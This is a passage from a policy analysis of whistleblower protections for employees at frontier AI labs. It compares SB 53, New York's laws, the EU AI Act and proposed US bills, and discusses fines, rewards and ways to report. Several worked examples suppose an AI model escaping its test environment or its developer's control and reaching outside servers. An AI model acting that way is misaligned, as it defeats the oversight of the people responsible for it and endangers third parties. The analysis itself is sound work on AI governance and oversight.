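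| Belief standard | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Anonymity | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | No special rule | The AI Office accepts anonymous reports | No special rule |
| Remedies | Early court orders, legal fees, other state remedies | Reinstatement, back pay, civil penalty, punitive damages | Interim relief, full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
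| NDAs and arbitration | Bans contracts that block protected reports; no rule on arbitration | No special rule | No waiver of rights, including through arbitration | No waiver of rights; no forced arbitration |
| Rewards | None | None | No duty to pay | None |

### Two groups of employees in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report certain safety incidents (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

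The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects all employees who report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A large developer that ignores its own published framework is breaching SB 53, so any of its employees can report this and be protected.

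The scope of this definition is unclear. An engineer who maintains test servers might be the first to notice that a model can reach the internet, but a court could decide that safety was not part of the engineer's job. If 200 of a lab's 4,000 employees work on safety, a narrow reading would exclude 95% of the staff. Most EU countries have almost the opposite problem, because the law there often fails to protect reports that people make as part of their job.

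Late amendments narrowed SB 53. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The last change may also have reduced the number of covered employees, since SB 53 defines them by reference to these incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes the result as weaker than critics had wanted.

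### The catastrophic threshold

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

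The $1 billion test may protect fewer people than it appears to, because a covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the risk creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". A cyberattack could cost $2 billion without injuring anyone, so an employee who warned about it might have no protection even though the risk was catastrophic.

### The anonymous channel and early court orders

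Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. As Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes, the company must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Each quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

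Monthly updates improve on the Directive's three-month deadline. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, whereas the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone whose concern is honest but unreasonable can therefore use the channel but may have no protection if the company identifies them. The company could do so fairly easily if it opens the channel only to covered employees, because few people could have made the report.

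SB 53 gives employees stronger protection after a dismissal. An employee can ask a court for a temporary order, which might reinstate them, by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. The court must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, workers could get their jobs back during a dispute only after OSHA had upheld their complaint, which it very rarely did.

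The fines are much weaker. The $1 million maximum is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion a year. It applies to breaches such as misleading statements and unreported incidents, not to retaliation.

From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. This should give outsiders their first official figures on reporting by AI staff, although they won't include reports that stay inside a company.

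### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections, so AI staff rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

New York's Section 740 protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity causing it is legal. Sayidali and colleagues note that most other states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before they go to a public body, but they can skip this step if, for instance, they reasonably fear an imminent and serious danger to the public. New York therefore protects more kinds of AI staff than California, although it has no whistleblower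 law specifically for them.

The European Union's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still exchange messages with officials. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in their paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of them advised on setting it up.

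Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a lab that ignores a serious danger may already be breaking the law. That would make the Directive more useful than its focus on breaches suggests. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when staff may first notice a danger. It is unclear how regulators will reconcile this exemption with the duty to reduce risks that arise during development.

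### Three proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labour. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* still listed the bill and its House version as only introduced.

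Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to pass nearly identical protections faster that month by filing them as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", which here means senators could take it up later. It was one of more than 200 amendments listed that day. By mid-October the House had passed its own defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and the amendment will become law only if the final text includes it.

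The third proposal is an anti-retaliation section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft for comment on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues think the section shares some of the strengths of S. 1792, including a reasonable-belief standard and a ban on forced arbitration.

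The draft could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. If the final wording covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, Californians could lose the anonymous channel and early court orders unless Congress replaced them.

In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It is a stand-alone bill, drawn from the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena,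 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The most important phrase in S. 1792, "substantial and specific danger", comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have interpreted the phrase for three decades. When applying it, the Federal Circuit appeals court considers how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

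A danger can meet the standard without being catastrophic. In 2010 the Federal Circuit found that Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police, had met it by warning that reduced patrols on a parkway were leading to more traffic accidents. A few extra accidents would fall far below SB 53's threshold.

The word "specific" still excludes many warnings. A researcher who says that a particular model can get out of a particular test environment through a faulty connection would probably qualify, but one who says that the company is building something too dangerous to control probably would not, even if that warning concerned far more lives. The standard therefore suits reports of failed tests and missing safeguards better than it suits objections to a lab's whole strategy, like the one Jacob Coxon made on leaving Anthropic.

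S. 1792 also adds a condition that the older law doesn't have: the employee must report a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, not just the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete these words, because the employee would otherwise have to show both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate. A company could then defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one.

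The condition may also leave an employee's first report unprotected. An employee who has just discovered a danger and mentions it to a manager may not be reporting a failure to respond, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. Most whistleblowers begin with a conversation like this, and retaliation often begins then too. The drafters may have wanted to give companies a fair chance to fix the problem, but they could do that by setting a deadline for responding and still protect the first report.

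### A model that might break out

Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face incident and warned the government. A more general version of their example shows how the laws and bills differ. Suppose a researcher who tests a model's hacking skills finds that it could probably escape the test environment and reach another company's servers. The researcher can't name any law that the test would break. Their manager decides to run the test anyway, and the researcher wants to tell someone outside the lab.

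In California the researcher is probably a covered employee, and SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and escapes from control. However, the expected harm may be too small to qualify. Some stolen files and a week of repairs would be far below the threshold, though the harm might exceed it if the other company runs hospital systems. In that case, the researcher could tell the Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53's rule on lawful dangers doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office accepts incident reports from the public.

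In New York, the researcher would not need to predict 50 casualties and could report to a public body after telling the manager. But section 740 covers only dangers to public health or safety, and a break-in at a software company may not pose one.

S. 1792 would probably give the researcher the best protection in the United States, because it also covers national security and the manager has already refused to act. Under it, the researcher could tell a regulator, the police or any member of Congress. The defence-bill amendment should have much the same effect. The House draft is harder to judge. Sayidali and colleagues treat protection for reporting dangers that break no law as the feature that sets S. 1792 apart, so the House draft may not offer it.

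In the European Union, the researcher could argue anonymously to the AI Office that the lab had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The exemption for testing before release might defeat that argument, but the researcher would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the rules applied. If the AI Office did nothing, or the danger was imminent, the researcher might also be able to go public.

None of these texts clearly protects the researcher for warning the company whose servers are at risk, although that company could probably act fastest.

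If the lab runs the test and the model stays where it should, the researcher may still have been right about the risk, because a danger with a 10% chance of happening will fail to happen nine times in ten. A court would look at what the researcher knew at the time. A researcher who made an honest and reasonable mistake should still be protected under all of these texts, but one who overlooked an obvious firewall might not be. A researcher who invented the danger would have no protection under any of them.

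### Evaluators, shares and deadlines

Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 but would extend it to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it would not clearly protect an outside evaluator from a lab that doesn't pay them. For example, a METR researcher who found that a lab had hidden test results would have protection against METR but perhaps not against the lab. The extension seems sensible, since labs increasingly rely on outsiders to check their work.

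Gitau and colleagues also worry that courts may not count unvested shares as back pay. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44–57% of it in shares or similar assets. They suggest that a remedy without shares could cover only 20–30% of the loss. That looks too low for someone who loses one year's pay, because S. 1792 doubles back pay. If cash is 43–56% of the total, twice the cash is 86–112% of a year's full pay. The shortfall would be much worse for someone who lost several years of unvested shares. Congress could settle whether these count as back pay by mentioning shares explicitly in the bill.

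Employees on work visas who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work while a retaliation complaint is pending. Without such a protection, double back pay may not reassure an employee who would have to leave the country before receiving it.

The proposals also include fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company that earns $20 billion, that would be up to $200 million for a single dismissal. Managers would take a fine that large seriously, but it could also push companies to settle weak claims or keep people who deserved to be dismissed. Another proposal would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does. This would help most with quick dismissals, though an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the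 90 days had passed.

S. 1792 may also give workers less time than it appears to. It allows up to six years to sue in federal court, but workers must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedures of an aviation law, which sets a 90-day deadline. If that deadline applies, a worker who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim, much as Paul Somers lost the chance to use Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress could prevent this by setting a longer deadline in the bill.

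The bill would stop companies from enforcing an NDA against someone who makes a protected report, but companies could still use the NDA, and even an unenforceable clause can deter people from reporting. SB 53 is better on this point because it bans companies from making such contracts with covered employees. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

### Secrets, weak reports and rewards

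The main argument for narrow laws is that reports can reveal information that should stay secret. A detailed account of how a model could escape might help someone bring that about. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports from public-records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. S. 1792 lets employees report to any member of Congress but sets no rules for how recipients store the reports. A secure office for technical reports would protect sensitive information better than limiting who may speak.

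Broader protection could also bring in more weak reports, but the number should be manageable because there are few frontier labs. If ten labs employed 5,000 people each and one employee in 100 reported a danger each year, officials would receive 500 reports a year, compared with the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The volume may be less of a problem than finding officials who can judge the reports.

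Gitau and colleagues propose protecting people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent and serious. They argue that this could partly replace heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while insiders warned the public of any danger. Publicity made OpenAI back down over its exit agreements. But a newspaper can't order a lab to stop a test, so public warnings seem more useful as a backup to a regulator than as a substitute for one.

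None of the AI whistleblower laws and bills offers a reward. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that Congress usually provides rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not yet done for AI. By contrast, the Congressional Record describes S. 1473 as a bill to create a whistleblower incentive programme for export controls. If Congress passed both S. 1473 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who reported illegal sales of AI chips might earn a reward, while a colleague who reported a dangerous model would get only protection from retaliation.

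## Which lessons carry over to AI safety disclosures

The laws and bills for AI staff borrow most of their provisions from finance, government contracting and workplace safety. How well these provisions will work at frontier labs depends on five differences: the dangerous conduct may be legal, there may be no fine to share with the whistleblower, staff may have millions of dollars in company shares at risk, few people know each secret, and a report can spread dangerous or valuable information.

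### Where the older evidence fits badly

Most of the evidence on rewards comes from fraud, where an investigator can compare a bill or a set of accounts with a rule. A report about a dangerous but lawful model requires a judgement about how likely the harm is, and competent experts may disagree. Protection from retaliation carries over more easily than rewards. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point to laws for federal employees, railway workers and staff in Illinois that already protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Such laws can also cover harms well short of a catastrophe. Gantt, in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, imagines an employee who warned early that some AI models encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. That harm would count as a danger to public health under S.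 1792, but probably not as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

When labs must publish safety claims, they can also break the law by misleading the public about a danger that is itself lawful. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A researcher who knows that a summary left out a failed test could therefore report the summary as misleading, much as the pump engineer could report what the company had told investors.

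The sums at stake are much larger than in the older evidence. The earlier worked example used a loss of $97,000, while Kokotajlo risked equity worth nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues, or about $1.7 million according to Gantt. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues note that staff often depend on tender offers, which are share sales controlled by the company. A lab could let a whistleblower keep their shares but exclude them from the next sale, and a law that only forbids taking shares back would not prevent this.

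Anonymity protects whistleblowers least when few people know the information they report. If only two researchers saw a test result and one reported it anonymously, a manager might punish both. In their guide *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026), who advocate stronger protection, propose protecting anyone the employer perceives as a whistleblower, which would let the researcher who stayed silent sue too.

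The small number of labs makes it easier for officials to hide a tip among routine requests. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. After a tip about a failed test, officials could ask every lab to include its results on that kind of test with the next summary. A manager would then have much less reason to suspect that someone at their own lab had talked. This duty covers only summaries, so lawmakers would have to make sure that officials can also demand test results.

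The last difference is mainly an argument against public disclosure. A leaked invoice is of little use to a criminal, but an account of how to make a model help with a biological weapon could do great damage, and a new training method could be very valuable to a rival. Katyal (2018), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Christopher Wylie risked liability under nondisclosure agreements to reveal that Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. His disclosure started several federal inquiries without giving anyone a dangerous capability. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that well-designed protections can avoid violating trade secrets. This is plausible for confidential reports to a regulator, but much harder to guarantee for disclosures to the press.

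### The fine needed to cover a $2 million risk

Suppose a researcher is certain to lose $2 million in shares by reporting, has a 10% chance that the report leads to a fine, and would receive 30% of it. Leaving aside moral satisfaction and other costs, the researcher breaks even when

0.10 × 0.30 × *F* = $2 million,

which gives a fine of about $67 million. A 10% chance may be too pessimistic, but even at the 35% used in the earlier example, the fine would have to be $19 million.

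The table compares the $67 million with the maximum fines in three AI laws. None of these laws pays rewards, so the table shows what would happen if lawmakers added an SEC-style share. The current New York figures come from the amended text published by the New York State Senate, and the older figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

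| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum fines needed to reach $67 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 67 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 23 |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | 3 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1, if revenue exceeds about $2.2 billion |

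AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the maximum EU fine as 7% of global revenue, but that rate applies to prohibited uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models face the lower maximum in the table.

One maximum fine under SB 53 would give this researcher an expected reward of $30,000. That fine would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million. EU fines could be large enough, since a lab with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million. But regulators may impose far less, and EU law does not require member states to pay whistleblowers.

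California came closer with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes SB 1047's penalties as up to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $700 million to train, the first fine could have reached $70 million.

### Beri and Baker's whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive and investigate tips, protect the people who send them and pay rewards. It would publicise itself through press releases and mandatory training, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. It could also offer special visas for informants abroad and witness protection against violent threats, since at least four of the 30 famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied received death threats. They know of only one other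 paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than theirs.

Under the proposal, the office would help enforce domestic AI rules, export controls on AI chips, and international agreements that a country might secretly break. Because all three involve breaking a rule, the design suits chip smuggling, where there is an offence and often a fine, but it would do less for someone worried about a lawful model. The office's advisers would assess whether a person had reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, so lawful dangers would need a separate test, such as the "substantial and specific danger" in S. 1792.

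Rewards would also fit better if labs needed a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that labs obtain government approval before they train and release the largest models. It also recommends rewarding staff who report violations and protecting their vested benefits. A lab that trained such a model without approval would break the law whether or not the model was dangerous, so officials could investigate and fine it.

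Beri and Baker's summary suggests rewards of 10–30%, like the SEC's, but their detailed recommendations favour more than 30% unless fines are already large enough. They argue that labs can gain a great deal by breaking the rules and that whistleblowers may give up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry. Both are good reasons for a larger reward, and Givati's model supports them. But raising the percentage helps only within a limited range of fines. In the $2 million example, the share the researcher needs is

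*s* = $2 million / (0.10 × *F*) = $20 million / *F*.

If the fine is below $20 million, the researcher would not break even if awarded all of it. A $40 million fine would require a 50% share. Above $67 million a 30% share is enough, and above $200 million 10% is. Raising the percentage would therefore make no difference under SB 53, because its fines are far too small, and would be unnecessary for the largest EU fines.

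Lawmakers who want rewards to work should therefore raise fines first. Deterrence requires higher fines anyway, because a lab that gains $100 million by releasing a model early can ignore a $1 million fine however many employees report it. Beri and Baker would introduce generous rewards slowly, since companies might use an extreme programme as an argument against audits. They also suggest treating auditors differently, because auditors' jobs already give them a reason to find problems.

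### Protecting shares and salaries

The $67 million figure applies only if the researcher is certain to lose the shares. A law can reduce that risk more easily than it can create very large fines. In an example with invented probabilities, a researcher who reports has a 25% chance of losing $2 million in vested shares and a 50% chance of losing a year's salary of $300,000.

| Protection | Expected loss of shares | Expected loss of salary | Total |
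|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $150,000 | $650,000 |
| A law cuts the chance of losing shares to 5% | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| A fund also replaces a year's salary | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

If the researcher had a 10% chance of receiving 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be about $22 million for them to break even without protection, but only $3.3 million with both measures.

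Protecting vested shares costs the public almost nothing, because the employee has already earned them. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add one sentence that treats taking back equity as retaliation. Ganz and Koch want the law to count lost equity as part of compensation. The first rule would do more to reassure someone still deciding whether to report, though no study has measured either rule's effect on reporting. The first rule should also forbid excluding whistleblowers from share sales. Unvested shares are harder to protect, since employees normally lose them when they leave for any reason.

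The evidence for replacing a salary is stronger, because American workers filed more safety complaints after unemployment benefits rose. The benefit increases were far smaller than an AI researcher's pay, so the effect may be a different size for AI researchers. The $300,000 in the example is realistic, since Ganz and Koch's figures for engineers at Anthropic imply median pay of roughly $240,000 to $310,000 a year, excluding equity.

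If ten labs produce 500 reports a year, as assumed earlier, and one reporter in ten loses their job, a fund would pay 50 people a total of $15 million a year. The labs could finance this at an average of $1.5 million each. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Some people who expected to be fired for poor work might file a weak report to claim a year's pay. The fund could limit this by paying monthly and stopping if independent advisers found no reasonable basis for the report.

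### Fixed payments from a public fund

A fixed payment could reward a useful report even when it leads to no fine. If other protections reduced the researcher's expected loss to $100,000, a 50% chance of receiving $200,000 would cover it. Without those protections, the payment would have to be $1.3 million. The laboratory experiments on fixed rewards are relevant, but their stakes were tiny.

Deciding which reports deserve payment would be difficult. With no breach for a court to rule on, officials would have to judge whether a report revealed a substantial danger that the lab had failed to deal with. They would also lose a safeguard against collusion, because keeping the reward smaller than the sanction stops a whistleblower and a company from profiting together, and without a sanction any reward is too large. An employee could also create a fault in order to report it. The fund should therefore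 pay only after experts confirm the danger, and should not pay anyone who helped cause it.

### Objections to paying for safety reports

False reports are the most familiar worry. Larger rewards strengthen deterrence only if true reports are much more likely to succeed than false ones, and officials may find an AI model harder to judge than an invoice. But experts with access to the model can often repeat the test that a report describes, whereas investigators cannot repeat a conversation about a bribe. General predictions of disaster cannot be checked this way, so they would be a poor basis for payment, although they can still deserve protection.

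Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine can also make waiting profitable. If a fault would bring a $10 million fine today and a $40 million fine after an accident, a 30% share rises from $3 million to $12 million. The SEC discourages this by reducing awards for delay, and an insider who waits also risks a colleague reporting first. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's data first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but few of them had a reward to wait for, and a year is a long time in AI development. A payment that doesn't depend on the size of the fine and shrinks with each week of unexplained delay would remove the gain from waiting.

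It is harder to assess whether payment would crowd out moral motivation. Many safety researchers chose their field for moral reasons, so payment might weaken an unusually strong motive. Given the experimental results, a token reward would probably be a mistake. Replacing lost salary may avoid much of the problem because it compensates for a loss instead of paying for the report, but nobody has tested this with AI staff.

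A lab might also fear that a rival would hire its researchers and encourage them to report their old employer. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A $200,000 payment would hardly affect where such people work. The greater risk is that a departing researcher copies secret documents, supposedly for a report, and gives them to the new employer. A law can address this by protecting disclosure to officials and letting the company sue over any other use. Tips from competitors may still be accurate, and the SEC accepts them.

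### Whether internal channels and audits should come first

An internal report can go the same day to someone able to stop a test, while an agency may need weeks to understand the problem. Colleagues know the system well enough to spot an innocent explanation, and the details stay inside the company. Most whistleblowers also seem to prefer this route. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* cites an SEC figure that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried internal routes. Based on Iwasaki's model, very large external rewards could also stop the early conversations that prevent harm.

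Audits can also find problems before any employee has to risk a job. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for a team inside each lab that is independent of senior management, reports to the board, and checks whether the company's risk management works. The team would also receive whistleblowers' reports. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with better fraud prevention. These points make a strong case for getting internal systems right before building a new government office.

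One argument against requiring staff to report internally first is that the report may reach the person who made the dangerous decision. That could be a chief executive who has decided to launch a model despite a failed test and faces competitive pressure to go ahead. Another argument is that managers learn whom to suspect before anyone outside knows about the danger. In the British advice-line records, management seldom supported the person who reported, although people with good experiences had less reason to call.

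Schuett acknowledges that senior management can also capture an internal audit team, and that the team's success depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Most American labs also have no general duty to undergo audits, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its case for whistleblower protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law dropped earlier drafts' requirement for third-party audits.

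Ganz and Koch cite Katyal's figure that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This evidence is limited because it can cover only frauds that came to light. Ganz and Koch also don't separate reports made inside a company from reports to the authorities, so some of the 40% may be evidence for internal channels.

The benefits of internal channels justify building them, but not requiring people to use them first. Researchers who trust the internal channel will usually choose it because it is faster, and those who don't may have good reasons that lawmakers can't foresee. The right to report elsewhere also gives managers a reason to respond. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes how Justice Department incentives for rapid external reporting pressure companies to deal with AI concerns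 quickly.

A lab needs both auditors and whistleblowers because they find different things. An auditor can check that the lab ran every test it promised, while an insider may know that the team deliberately chose an easy version of a test.

### A path for one report

Suppose again that a researcher believes a model could escape its test environment, and the manager plans to run the test next week. The table sets out a path for the researcher's report and labels the evidence for each step. No step has outcome data from AI labs. "Data" means researchers have compared outcomes for a similar step in another field. "Analogy only" means other fields use the step but have little evidence of its effect. "Untested" means there is hardly any record to judge the step by.

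| Step | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice before reporting | Untested | New advice services for AI staff |
| Internal recipient independent of management | Data, but thin | 38% of 21 first reports to audit, compliance or a hotline looked promising, against 11% of 349 to line managers |
| Deadline for an answer | Analogy only | EU Directive |
| Right to go to an agency at any time | Data, but thin | 53% of 19 first reports to regulators looked promising |
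| Technical experts at the agency | Analogy only | Accountants and market specialists at the SEC |
| Secure handling of evidence | Analogy only | Court seals in qui tam suits |
| Protected contact with outside evaluators | Untested | Labs' agreements with groups such as METR |

The researcher first speaks to a lawyer, who explains what the law protects, and to a technical expert, who looks for an innocent explanation. Beri and Baker would put these advisers inside the whistleblower office, but a separate body seems better because the researcher may not want to tell the government anything before deciding whether to report.

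If the concern remains, the researcher can report it to the head of internal audit, who answers to a board committee. Ganz and Koch want the internal channel to be independent of the company's lawyers as well as its executives, which is sensible because the lawyers' job is to defend the company. The head of internal audit should be able to demand a written answer from the manager and ask the committee to postpone the test.

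The EU Directive's three-month deadline is too long for a concern about a test planned for next week. A lab could promise an answer within 24 hours when the danger is imminent and within two weeks otherwise. Very short deadlines may produce hurried reassurances, so the answer should state what someone checked. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. Beri and Baker's cases suggest it is only about as common as fear of retaliation, but that is still a good reason for a deadline.

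The researcher can go to an agency at any point, without telling the lab. Ganz and Koch want such agencies to have ready access to technical experts. Few agencies can match a lab's salaries, so they may have to borrow specialists from universities or government research institutes. The agency also needs the power to delay a test. If it can only ask the lab to reconsider, the researcher has taken a large risk just to have the agency repeat their request.

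A whistleblower's first message to the agency should describe what could happen, how soon, and who can confirm it, but leave out instructions for making it happen. Experts can then examine the evidence in a secure room or at the lab. AGORA's text of SB 53 limits access to labs' own reports on internal use to officials with a specific need to know. The bill sets no similar rule for whistleblower reports held by the Attorney General, and lawmakers should add one. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* raises the option of a government office to handle disclosures securely.

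Outside evaluators may be able to check the claim fastest, but the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI show why staff might hesitate to talk to them. A lab and its evaluators could agree in advance on a written list of what staff may share, and the lab could promise not to discipline anyone for sharing anything on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing whistleblower protections with safe harbours, which protect outside evaluators from legal action for good-faith testing. Sayidali and colleagues add that labs can revoke a tester's access under their terms of service. A lab must be able to cut off someone who steals data, but it could be required to explain to the agency why it cut off a tester who had just reported a danger.

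If the agency also fails to act, the researcher may want to go public. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in American AI laws because this would be unprecedented there, although they acknowledge that international best practice protects it in urgent or grave cases. Their objection seems to be about what lawmakers will accept, and it isn't evidence that public disclosure does harm. A narrower rule might be easier to pass. After a missed deadline, it would let the researcher reveal that they had warned of a serious danger and received no answer, but not publish the technical details.
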